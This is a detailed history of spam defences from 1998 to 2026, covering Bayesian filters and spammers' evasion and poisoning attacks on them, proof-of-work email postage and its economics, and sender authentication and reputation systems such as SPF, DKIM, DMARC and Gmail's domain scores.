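"A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail" (1998) describes a filter trained on 1,538 messages and tested on 251 later ones. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it marked as junk were junk. With the addition of about 35 phrases and 20 other characteristics, such as the type of domain in the sender's address and whether the message had arrived at night, it caught 98.3% and misfiled no legitimate mail. In a more realistic test on everything one person received in a week, it caught 36 of 45 junk messages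 and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was a spam message that an acquaintance had forwarded with a comment.

Graham's essay made statistical spam filtering popular, and within months he counted over 30 such filters. His own filter learned from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It doubled the word counts from legitimate mail to reduce false positives, and judged each new message by the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 50%. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives.

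Those figures came from one person's mail, filtered with statistics from the same person's mail. Even if the test covered all 4,000 legitimate messages, finding no errors would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about one in 1,300. Graham also worried, in *Plan for Spam FAQ*, that this mail might be unusually easy to filter because it was full of references to programming. The name of the programming language Lisp, for instance, worked almost as a password, because Graham's correspondents used it and spammers did not. But Graham was proposing that every user have a filter trained on their own mail, so the test matched the proposal. *Plan for Spam, Version 2*, a notice posted under the name bugbear in January 2003, reported that Graham was missing only 2.5 spams in 1,000, although spam had become harder to filter.

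Some of this accuracy came from the message headers. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham discussed an earlier statistical filter that had done worse. Its designers had trained it on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, but Graham thought it mattered more that they had ignored the headers.

### Misspellings and innocent words

Spammers began by disguising the words that filters looked for. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported that John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, showed a conference at MIT examples such as "Vi*gra", "V1agra" and "V i a g r a". Other spammers got words past filters by splitting them with formatting code that readers did not see.

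A misspelling evaded a keyword list until somebody added it, but it evaded a statistical filter only briefly. If the spammer in the example writes "p1lls", a word the filter has no data on, the factor of 50 disappears. The odds drop to 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, and the message gets through. Once the user has marked a few such messages as spam, "p1lls" becomes stronger evidence than "pills", since hardly anyone writes it in legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, considered this a major advantage for defenders, because most of the content spammers add to evade filters occurs only in spam.

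Spammers then tried adding innocent words. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 10% of legitimate mail and 0.5% of spam. Adding it to the three-word message divides the odds of spam by 20, from 10,000 to 1 to 500 to 1, which lowers the probability to 99.8%, just below the threshold. It is hard, however, to know which words are innocent for a given filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming recalled padding a short spam with random words and getting only 0.04% of the copies delivered. Wittel and Wu had more success with common English words. When they added 100 of them to a spam that the free filter SpamBayes easily recognised, SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. Another free filter, CRM114, stopped every version. Critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, since most filters rely heavily on headers.

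In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts the weights of all the words together.

| How the attacker finds innocent words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages sent) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages sent) |
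|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies in public texts and in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Try words on the filter until enough of them work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Also search for the most effective words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Two other methods require an account behind the filter. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes one word at a time until the filter just barely blocks it, then adds single words to see which ones get it through.

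Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, far above what a mail provider could accept, though they attributed some of those errors to users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were easier to fool. A filter that must block less wanted mail needs stronger evidence before it blocks a message, so an attacker needs fewer innocent words to get past it. Real filters at the time were therefore probably more vulnerable than the table suggests.

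The best defense Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their word lists had made the two filters block between 63% and more than 99% less spam. After retraining on 5,000 messages, including spam padded with words from the lists, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the experiment tested the retrained filters against the same lists, not against new ones that spammers might keep compiling. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could compile new lists.

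Defenders could also stop attackers from learning which messages got through. Graham-Cumming recommended blocking remote images, because fetching one shows the spammer that somebody has opened the message. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* (2007) that Google's engineers decided not to sort the spam folder by score because spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived.

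### Pictures and templates

When a spammer puts the sales pitch in a picture, a word filter has little text to count. The filter can still use the headers, and a provider can run software to read the words in the picture, but Taylor and colleagues list this kind of reading among the useful checks that take a lot of computation. A provider handling many millions of messages a day pays for that computation, while a spammer using infected machines pays nothing extra to send the larger messages.

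Spammers used templates to evade a different defence. Providers could detect thousands of identical copies, a sign of spam, by comparing the checksums of incoming messages. In 1998 Cranor and LaMacchia warned that spammers could customise each copy. Graham predicted in 2002 that if checksum filters became a serious obstacle, spammers would generate messages like Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. A template with ten blanks and ten choices for each can produce ten billion different messages. The operators of Storm later did much the same with word lists.

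Templates that drew words from lists made each message unique, which defeated checksums, but a word filter could learn the words in the lists. To get past the filter, a spammer would have to make messages resemble the recipient's ordinary mail, which Graham thought would be very hard for a sales pitch.

A spammer could gain time, though, by replacing the template. Taylor and colleagues observed that the content and source of a concentrated campaign could change hourly, which left few examples to train a filter on. Google relied on users to report spam, but many seldom or never did. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, most of it could be labeled legitimate in the training data. Google's engineers used rules of thumb to limit this.

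### Poisoning the training data

Retraining gave attackers a way to change the filter, since anyone who could email a user could add to its training data. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd padded spam with common English words before training a filter on it. The filter then treated those words as signs of spam. The share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

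Graham-Cumming tried to make a filter more lenient by sending it spam whose text was a single random string of eight letters. A word's weight depends on the fraction of spam that contains it, so each extra message slightly weakened the real spam words. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams into one person's mailbox, and the user could defeat it by deleting rare words from the database. POPFile was easier to dilute because it counted every occurrence of a word, not just the number of messages containing it. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit this.

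In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried to make a filter block wanted mail so that its owner would switch it off. They added 101 messages, each listing 90,000 words common on Usenet, to a training set of 10,000 messages. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. They also tested an attack that a contractor might use to block a rival's bid. For each of 20 target emails, they used 300 attack messages containing 30% of the target's words, correctly guessed. This changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

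Their main defence was to measure how each new message affected the filter's accuracy before training on it. This caught all the dictionary messages and flagged none of 120 ordinary spams. The dictionary messages were conspicuous anyway, since when they made up 2% of the training set they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages combined. The defence failed against the attack aimed at a single email, because the damage would appear only when that email arrived.

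### Word filters by 2007

By 2007 a well-maintained filter could recognise most spam despite misspellings, padding and templates, as long as it kept receiving new examples. Taylor and colleagues reported that Google identified the vast majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders for lost mail. Besides analysing words, Google's system used handwritten rules, grouped similar messages together and kept a reputation score for each sender. It immediately marked mail from senders with very low scores as spam.

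Word statistics gave little help against messages with hardly any words or fraud that copied a bank's genuine wording. Graham had expected spam to shrink to something like a greeting, an invitation to look at a website and a link, leaving the filter mainly the link and the headers to analyze.

Filters also failed to make spam unprofitable, which Graham had hoped they would do. In 2002 he estimated that the lowest price for sending a million messages was about $200 and that they would draw at most 15 responses, or about $13 per response. A filter that stopped 95% of the messages would raise the cost per response to $267. But sending also became cheaper. Clayton and Laurie cited a 2004 survey in which spammers charged between $10 and $300 per million messages. At $10, a spammer who lost 95% of messages to filters would again pay about $13 per response, but would have to send 20 times as many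 messages to reach the same number of people. Clayton and Laurie put spam at 56% of all email in November 2003.

Spammers also began to send through reputable email services. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers used programs to open thousands of accounts at free services, and got people to solve the puzzles meant to keep such programs out. The spam then came from the same servers as mail from millions of legitimate users, so a blocklist could not refuse those servers without also losing wanted mail.

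## Attempts to make senders pay for each message, 1992–2007

Sending an extra message cost spammers almost nothing, so they could make up for filtering by sending more. Some researchers therefore looked for a charge per message that would be too high for spammers but that other people would hardly notice.

### Puzzles and stamps

Dwork and Naor, two computer scientists at IBM, presented the first such scheme at a conference in 1992, after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), they rejected payment in money because they thought a note between friends should not cost as much as a postage stamp. They proposed instead that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message.

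A suitable puzzle is slow to solve and quick to check, and solving one doesn't help with the next. Dwork and Naor's simplest example was finding a square root modulo a prime number, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by that prime. If the prime is 23, a square root of 3 is 7, because 7 × 7 is 49, which leaves a remainder of 3. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications, and checking it takes one. They suggested a puzzle that took ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check.

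The sender's program would use a hash function to derive each puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the text produces an unrelated number, so a solution for one recipient would not work for another. Each user could exempt frequent correspondents. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles, which it could use to let approved bulk mail through for a fee.

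Adam Back, who did not know of this work, announced a scheme called hashcash in March 1997 that needed no central authority. Debian's *hashcash*, the manual page for the program, gives this example of a later version of the stamp:

`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

The fields are a version number, the difficulty, the date (6 August 2004), the recipient, an unused field, a random string that keeps different senders' stamps distinct, and a counter. "Foo" stands in for an email address. The sender's program hashes the whole line repeatedly, changing the counter each time, until the hash begins with 24 zeros in binary. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, and each additional zero halves the chance of success. A stamp with k zeros therefore takes 2^k attempts on average, which is about a million for the default of 20 zeros and 17 million for 24.

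The recipient's program hashes the line once and counts the zeros. It also checks that the stamp carries the recipient's address, is no more than 28 days old, and is not in a database of used stamps. Back (2002) pointed out in *Hashcash* that an attacker could still spend a year making stamps dated for a single day and then flood a system on that day. Including an unpredictable public value in each stamp, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, would limit this.

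Back (1997), in *[ANNOUNCE] hash cash postage implementation*, expected that requiring a 20-bit stamp or one cent in electronic cash would put spammers out of business "overnight". A million messages would cost $10,000, more than Back thought they were likely to bring in. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, calculated that a ten-second puzzle per message would limit a computer to 8,000 messages a day, so spammers would need 250,000 to 375,000 machines to keep sending two to three billion a day. When a Microsoft researcher told the BBC that spammers would have to invest heavily in machines, Honig (2003), in *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, suggested replacing "invest" with "trojan", meaning that spammers would hijack machines rather than buy them. A month later, security companies estimated that the MyDoom virus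 alone had infected between half a million and a million computers.

Computers also differ greatly in speed. Ten seconds of work for a fast PC could take an hour or more on a handheld organiser. Memory speeds vary much less than processor speeds, so Dwork and colleagues designed a puzzle that spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. The sender's program follows a path through a table of random numbers too large for the processor's own fast memory. Each number it fetches helps determine where it looks next, so it cannot fetch several steps ahead. If the path does not end in a hash with the required zeros, the program starts another. The recipient retraces only the successful path. A television set-top box took only about four times as long as a workstation whose processor ran 13 times as fast. Back (2003) noted the paper's warning that spammers might be able to build cheap special-purpose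 hardware for such puzzles, but was unsure whether the warning was right.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

In 2004 Clayton and Laurie calculated how long a puzzle would have to take if every email carried one. They first estimated how many legitimate messages each computer sent. Market estimates put email traffic at 72.4 billion messages a day, 65% of it spam, which left about 25 billion legitimate messages from about 260 million computers, or roughly 100 each. They excluded mailing lists, which produced about 40% of legitimate mail, because a list could not solve a puzzle for every subscriber. This reduced the average to 60 messages a day per computer.

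They first considered a spammer who buys machines:

1. A $500 PC that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day. Electricity adds 25 cents and the internet connection up to 25 more, for a total of about 100 cents.
2. A spammer with 100 machines who wants to earn $100 a day needs another 100 cents from each, so each machine must bring in 200 cents.
3. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per message. At that price a machine has to send 40,000 messages a day, and a puzzle of 2.2 seconds is enough to hold it to that number.
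4. If sending became harder, however, the price could return to the 0.1 cents that spammers had once charged. At a response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser could pay that much for any product with a margin of at least $33.33, and mortgage leads were worth $50.
5. At 0.1 cents, a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take 43.2 seconds.

The limit of 2,000 messages is 33 times what an honest sender sends on average. But a spammer would buy fast machines, and even with memory-bound puzzles some machines were four times as fast as others, which cut the margin to about 8 times average honest use.

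A spammer who hijacks machines pays for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so for this case "Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work" calculates how much mail the machines could send in total. It assumes a million hijacked machines and a goal of reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, or 250 million messages a day. Each machine could then send 250 messages a day, about four times average use, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. A hijacked machine could solve puzzles in the background, which would be harder to notice than sending mail.

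Many people send far more messages than the average. Clayton and Laurie examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and counted how many the limits would have stopped.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per machine per day | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
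| Margin over average honest use | 8 | 4 |
| Customers above the daily margin | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers above the hourly limit | 5% (83 an hour) | 13% (11 an hour) |

The hourly limits stop more people because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles around the clock, while many customers switched on their computers just before sending their mail. (The paper prints the two hourly percentages in the opposite order, but the lower limit must stop more people.) The 5% figure is probably too low because the limit of 83 an hour does not account for customers with slower machines.

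The weakest step in the first calculation is the response rate, which came from a few newspaper examples. Kanich and colleagues later measured far fewer sales per message. At such rates most advertisers could not have paid 0.1 cents a message, so a much shorter puzzle would have been enough. The second calculation depends instead on the number of hijacked machines, which was known only roughly. MyDoom had infected one in 85 of the British provider's customers. The same rate across the internet would mean three million machines, which would lower the limit to 83 messages a day, not far above the average of 60.

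Requiring the same proof of work for every message can fail even if the puzzle is perfect. This was a problem for email because spammers could steal the computing power they were supposed to use, and honest users' sending volumes varied so much that any limit low enough to hurt spammers also stopped the busiest honest users. Clayton and Laurie thought proof of work would need a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between spammers and honest users, but they found a gap of less than one order of magnitude.

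### Charging strangers more

Back (2004), replying on a cryptography mailing list to a draft of the calculation, pointed to a project called CAMRAM that required senders to solve a puzzle only for the first message to a new correspondent. Once the recipient had replied, further messages needed no puzzle. Spammers would still have to solve puzzles because hardly anyone replies to spam. The puzzle could also be harder, since honest senders, who often write to people they already know, would solve it less often. Back had no figures on how much mail goes to new recipients and acknowledged that online shops, which write to many new customers, were a problem for the whole approach. Laurie (2004) answered that the paper had tested only pure proof of work, and that variations like this "introduce lots of complications".

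That September Back argued that even a 20-bit stamp on every message would slow hijacked machines by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. A home internet connection could deliver about 700 messages a second if the spammer sent each one to a hundred or more people at once, whereas a fast PC could make only two stamps a second. At that rate, however, a PC could still stamp 172,800 messages a day. The hijacked machines that Clayton and Laurie had observed sent about 21,000 a day, so the stamp would have slowed only machines that sent far more than those did.

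Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed making the difficulty of a sender's computational puzzles depend on the sender's reputation. One anti-spam company had found that more than 95% of mail from previously unseen IP addresses was malicious. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new address therefore had to solve a 350-second puzzle for each of its first 14 messages and a ten-second puzzle for each message after that. Whenever a filter marked one of its messages as spam, the puzzle time went back to 350 seconds for the next 14. In a simulation with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly marked 1% of legitimate mail, spammers spent 349 seconds per message on average and honest senders about 52.

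Most of the honest sender's 52-second average comes from the filter's mistakes. The chance that the filter has wrongly marked at least one of the sender's last 14 messages is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%. An honest sender therefore spends 350 seconds computing for about one message in eight, which accounts for about 46 seconds of the average. A newcomer's first 14 messages would take 82 minutes of computing.

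In *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006), posted on Internet and e-mail policy and practice, the email specialist John Levine objected that spammers had many hijacked machines in reserve and could look up which ones had good reputations, then send from those. How much they gained would depend on how quickly the system noticed. If the filter caught the first spam and everyone learned of it at once, a machine could send about one message before its puzzles became harder. If that took an hour, it could send 360 at ten seconds each, more than the 250 a day that Clayton and Laurie would have allowed. Levine also expected many complaints from the machines' owners when they could not send mail. In the comments on the same post at CircleID (2006), a reader remarked that Grandma could still write to a new correspondent after a six-minute puzzle. Levine replied that she would spend the wait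 on the phone trying to complain.

In 2007 Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed using the spam filter instead of reputation to decide which senders had to do extra computing. A suspicious message would require an hour of computing and any other message none. If the filter was right 99.9% of the time, honest senders would spend an average of 3.6 seconds per message, about a thousandth of what spammers spent. The filter could also be stricter, because a message it wrongly flagged would be delayed instead of lost. Gardner-Stephen thought it reasonable to require the computing for any message with even a 5% chance of being spam. But a threshold that low would flag more legitimate mail, so the thousandfold advantage would probably shrink. A spam variant that got past the filter would also avoid the computing.

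Requiring proof of work only from strangers or suspected spammers partly answers Clayton and Laurie's objection, since established senders can write as much as they like. Spammers can still steal computing time, though, and the system must also recognise established senders reliably. Clayton (2018) wrote in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that nobody had ever implemented a scheme that exempted friends, because it lacked the simplicity of a stamp that travels with the message.

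### Money, bonds and human effort

Few people supported charging real money. At one cent per message, the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day would have cost $91 billion a year, and anyone who hijacked a computer could have spent its owner's postage. Researchers at Microsoft worked on a more flexible kind of postage. *Bankable Postage for Network Services*, by Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, describes a server that issues tickets. A sender obtains tickets in advance and attaches one to each message, and the recipient checks with the server that the ticket is valid and unused. According to doc.surf's *Penny Black research project*, senders could get tickets by using computing time, passing a test of being human or paying money, and the server could refund the tickets, which could make wanted mail free. But Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, warned that a central server might let Microsoft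 learn who was writing to whom, which none of its competitors would accept.

Senders could also be asked to post a bond, and could lose some or all of it if they misbehaved. In 1997 Back suggested that users of an anonymous email service deposit $25 and forfeit it if they broke the rules. IronPort, an email equipment maker, ran a program called Bonded Sender, in which bulk mailers lost part of a deposit if too many recipients complained. Clayton and Laurie thought this approach might help with one-way mailing lists, such as a cinema's weekly programme. A bond costs a well-behaved sender little however much it sends, so it avoids the problem that honest senders send very different amounts of mail. But somebody has to identify the sender and judge the complaints.

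To keep programs from opening accounts, free email services required people to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles that usually showed distorted letters. Camp and Liu (2012), in *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, count such tests as a form of proof of work. In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues studied the services that hired people to solve CAPTCHAs for spammers and found prices as low as $1 per thousand solutions, or 0.1 cents each.

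If every email had required a CAPTCHA, solving them for a million messages would have cost $1,000 at that price, more than twelve times the $80 or less that spammers charged to send the messages. But email providers asked for a CAPTCHA only when someone opened an account. If each account sent 100 messages before the provider closed it, the CAPTCHAs added $10 per million messages. CAPTCHAs could raise spammers' costs substantially only if providers also closed accounts quickly.

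### Who would go first

Stamps were of little use until most people had adopted them. A recipient who refused unstamped mail would lose messages from everyone without the software, and a sender gained nothing from stamps that no one checked. Liu acknowledged that every proof-of-work model assumed universal adoption. GNU's *Hashcash*, part of the manual for a mail program that could add the stamps, likewise says the method relies on all of a user's correspondents supporting it.

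Back therefore promoted hashcash as protection against false positives, proposing that filters exempt stamped mail. A user could benefit as soon as some recipients' filters recognised the stamps, and unstamped mail still got through. But filters still had to stop the spam. Since 2025, website operators have been able to go further and set similar puzzles for web crawlers, because a site can require every visitor to solve one without waiting for other sites to do the same.

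## Sender identity and reputation, 2003–2026

Any scheme that charged strangers more than friends needed a reliable way to tell who had sent a message, and email did not have one. A sender could write any name in the From line. IP addresses were harder to fake, but a spammer could get a new one by hijacking another computer. From 2003, email providers therefore tried to identify the domain (a name such as example.com) responsible for each message, and then to keep a record of how that domain behaved.

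### Three checks on a forged message

A fraudster can use a hijacked home computer to send a message that seems to come from service@bank.example. The message carries two sender addresses, which need not match. Readers see the one in the From header, and mail servers return undeliverable mail to the other, the envelope address.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, checks the envelope address. The owner of a domain publishes a list in the DNS of the machines allowed to send its mail. If a fraudster using a home computer writes bank.example on the envelope, the check fails because the computer is not on the bank's list. If the fraudster instead writes crook.example, a domain whose list includes the home computer, SPF passes, and the reader still sees the bank's address in the From line. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of 12 million domains, found that 56.5% published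 an SPF list.

Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending service signs each message with a private key, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from the DNS of the domain named in the signature. A fraudster impersonating a bank does not have the bank's key, but can sign as a domain the fraudster controls, such as crook.example, or leave the message unsigned. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) points out that DKIM does not specify what a receiver should do when a signature fails.

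DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address the reader sees. *Forward Pass* (2023) describes DMARC's "alignment test", which compares the domain in the From header with the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. By default only the registered names must match, so news.bank.example matches bank.example. Here the From header contains the bank's domain and the only verified domain is crook.example, so the message fails. The bank uses its DMARC record to tell receivers whether to deliver such messages anyway, put them in the spam folder or reject them.

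Instead of forging an address, a fraudster can register a new domain such as bank-secure.example, publish correct records for it, and pass all three checks. In *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, John Levine gave the example of a message that provably comes from flurble.net, a domain the recipient has never heard of, and called authentication useless without some kind of reputation database. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) reports that spammers were among the first to adopt authentication. An article in eWeek argued that this helped defenders, because a sender with a verified name can acquire a bad record under it.

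### Gmail's reputation score

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Gmail kept such records. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is in essence a percentage:

reputation = 100 × non-spam messages / (spam messages + non-spam messages)

Both the filter and the users supply the counts. Hearn (2014), a former member of Gmail's abuse team, adds in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that the score is a moving average and that users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" weigh much more than the filter's own verdicts. This lets users correct the filter. Suppose the filter wrongly classifies all 1,000 messages from a newsletter as spam, giving it a score of 0, and each click counts as much as 50 automatic verdicts (an invented weight). If 20 readers click "Not Spam", they add 1,000 to the non-spam count and raise the score to 50.

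*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of Taylor's paper, explains how Gmail used the score. Gmail sent mail from domains below a low threshold, say 5, to the spam folder, and mail from domains above a high one, say 80, to the inbox. It used a statistical filter only on mail from the few domains in between. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor's finding that spam domains clustered around zero, while most others scored between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2. Taylor argued that a score of zero was trustworthy because users who disagreed would have marked the messages as not spam.

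Gmail used SPF and DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, to find the domain responsible for a message. Many domains published neither, so Gmail also guessed from a machine's IP address whether the machine was likely to belong to the domain. Metro reports that Gmail still could not authenticate 26% of legitimate mail and could authenticate only about 40% of spam. Metro found it odd that the paper did not say what happened to the rest.

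Taylor acknowledged that Google's system got no reports from users who downloaded their mail into another program. Hearn explains that most "not spam" reports are simply messages that nobody marked, so an unmarked message counts in the sender's favour. Spammers also opened free accounts and marked their own messages as wanted. The first version of the system recalculated scores in batches that took hours to settle, and a new spammer's mail could get through in the meantime, so Google replaced it with one that updated continuously. Hearn thought even a three-minute delay would be too long.

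Gmail later gave reputations to other features of a message, such as the domains it linked to, and let them affect one another. If a known bad link appeared in mail from an unknown IP address, the address also got a bad reputation. A spammer who changed everything except one small detail could therefore lose all the new addresses and links at once. In another message from 2014, about Google's plans for encrypted email, Hearn estimated that the reputations of sending addresses and linked domains caught "perhaps 90%+" of spam, and that filters caught comparatively little by analysing text. Hearn attributed this to the cost of addresses and domains, which spammers needed in large numbers. In *A Zero Spam Mail System*, a 2019 discussion on a mailing list for email engineers, Google's Brandon Long said that Gmail's system had grown and sped up but that Taylor would still recognise it.

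### Judging the connection

Gmail's score is tied to a domain and depends on users reporting spam. Two research groups tried to judge senders from the network connection alone.

Venkataraman, Sen and colleagues, in *Exploiting Network Structure for Proactive Spam Mitigation* (2007), studied a company mail server with about 700 mailboxes. The server received 1.4 million legitimate messages and 27 million spam messages over 166 days. Fewer than 2% of the IP addresses active on a given day sent an appreciable mixture of the two. Over half of the legitimate mail came from a small group of addresses that sent little spam and appeared on at least 30 days.

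Most spamming addresses disappeared quickly, but the blocks of addresses they belonged to lasted longer. The study grouped addresses into blocks that were probably run by the same administrators. Blocks that sent at least 90% spam and appeared on 20 or more days accounted for over 92% of all spam, while individual spamming addresses that lasted as long accounted for only about 20%. Filters could therefore judge a new address by the record of its block.

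Refusing mail on this basis would have blocked legitimate messages. About 7% of legitimate mail came from addresses with a high proportion of spam, though some of that was probably spam that the filter had mislabelled. The researchers therefore proposed using reputation only to decide which mail to accept first when a server was overloaded. In their example, a server can handle 100 messages a second and receives 20 legitimate ones. If a spammer raises its rate from 80 messages a second to 179, the server has to drop about half of all messages at random. The spammer then gets about 90 messages accepted instead of 80, and about half the legitimate mail is lost. In a simulation, giving priority to senders with good records tripled the amount of legitimate mail accepted under overload.

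Hao, Syed and colleagues measured false positives in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009). They used logs from the security company McAfee covering about 25 million messages a day in late 2007. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam. Machines that sent spam tended to have many other senders at nearby addresses, and 90% of the spamming machines had none of the usual mail or web services open to connections. The most useful signal was which network the address belonged to, usually an internet provider's. Twenty networks contained 42% of the spamming addresses.

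The researchers trained a classifier on these signals and set it to catch 70% of spam, about as much as blocklists caught at the time.

| Information used | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% |
| Everything available from the first packet of data | 0.44% |
| Also the number of recipients and message length | 0.29% |
| Also the sender's previous 24 hours | 0.20% |
| Same, with exemptions for 50 often misjudged networks | 0.14% |
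| Full history version, only addresses new to the classifier | 5.2% |

These rates probably make the classifier look somewhat more accurate than it was, because the tests included only messages that McAfee's own system had classified with certainty. The last line matters most for new senders. Without any history for them, the classifier wrongly flagged about one legitimate message in 19, 26 times the rate for senders overall. Hao and colleagues suggested using the classifier for a first pass, with slower filters examining whatever it flagged.

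### What a new name costs

A spammer can reword a message for free, but a new domain has no history, and a good one takes time to build. Reputation systems therefore have to decide how to score newcomers. Singaraju and Kang noted that too high a starting score would let spammers profit by repeatedly switching to new names, while too low a score would shut out honest newcomers. In their design, a sender's score rose slowly and fell fast. The blocklist operator Spamhaus likewise says that a reputation is much easier to ruin than to repair, and that this is deliberate.

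Reputation raises the cost per message by the price of an identity divided by the number of messages that identity delivers before its score collapses. If a domain costs $10 (an invented price) and delivers a million messages, it adds $10 per million, which a spammer would hardly notice. If the filter recognises the domain after 10,000 messages, it adds $1,000 per million, more than twelve times the retail price of sending spam that Kanich and colleagues cited. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how quickly the filter recognises a bad sender, which explains why Google rebuilt its system for speed.

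Spammers tried to obtain names cheaply or to use somebody else's:

- **Throwaway domains.** Spammers bought randomly named domains in bulk under cheap endings such as .cc, until registrars began to crack down and the reputation of the endings themselves collapsed. *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF* (2022) proposes finding such domains from their SPF records and DNS traffic, so the records that spammers publish to pass authentication can help to expose them.
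- **Aged domains.** A spammer can register a domain and leave it unused for months, or buy one that its owner has let expire and inherit its past. Waiting costs little more than the registration fee, so age alone is weak evidence. A record of wanted mail is harder to fake, because recipients have to supply it.
- **Borrowed websites.** To avoid linking to domains with bad reputations, spammers created pages on blogging sites and used services that shorten web addresses. Google eventually connected its spam filter to its hosting services, so that a page whose reputation collapsed went offline automatically.
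- **Free webmail.** The free accounts that spammers were already using also gave their mail valid authentication. Gmail left the customer's own IP address out of the headers, which protected privacy but helped spammers hide. Between about 2006 and 2010 much of the abuse team's work went into blocking automated sign-ups. According to Hearn, the black-market price of Gmail accounts rose from about $25 per thousand to four times that.
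- **Hijacked accounts.** From about 2010, some spammers broke into accounts with stolen passwords and wrote to the owners' contacts. Filters had relied heavily on the rule that friends do not send spam, and Hearn says that the hijackings broke it completely for a time. Google took about two and a half years to bring them under control.

At $100 per thousand accounts, if Google closes each one after 100 messages, accounts alone cost $1,000 per million messages, a hundred times as much as the CAPTCHAs would on the same assumption. Hearn thought the price could not go much higher because large websites let wrongly suspected users verify themselves with a code sent to a phone, and above that price it is cheaper for a spammer to buy SIM cards in bulk. Hijacking an account avoids the expense, since its owner has already earned the reputation. SPF, DKIM and DMARC cannot detect the theft because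 they verify the domain, not the person using the account.

### Rules for bulk senders

By 2009 most large providers used sender reputation, according to the industry group MAAWG (2009). But they still accepted mail with no authentication, partly because many legitimate senders had never set it up. Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%, Google reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023).

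In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to take effect from February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day, even once. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC and let people leave a marketing list with one click. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day, those limits are five and fifteen reports.

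*Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a guide for commercial senders, dates similar rules at Microsoft to May 2025. Another such guide, *Best Practices*, says they cover domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to consumer addresses such as outlook.com and hotmail.com. Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025. It currently requires the From address to match either SPF or DKIM, and says it will probably require both eventually.

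The DMARC rules require bulk senders to publish a record, but senders can use it to ask receivers to take no action against forgeries. A spammer can also stay below the bulk-sender threshold by dividing a million messages a day among slightly more than 200 domains, each of which needs only SPF or DKIM. But the spammer then has to pay for all those domains and maintain the reputation of each.

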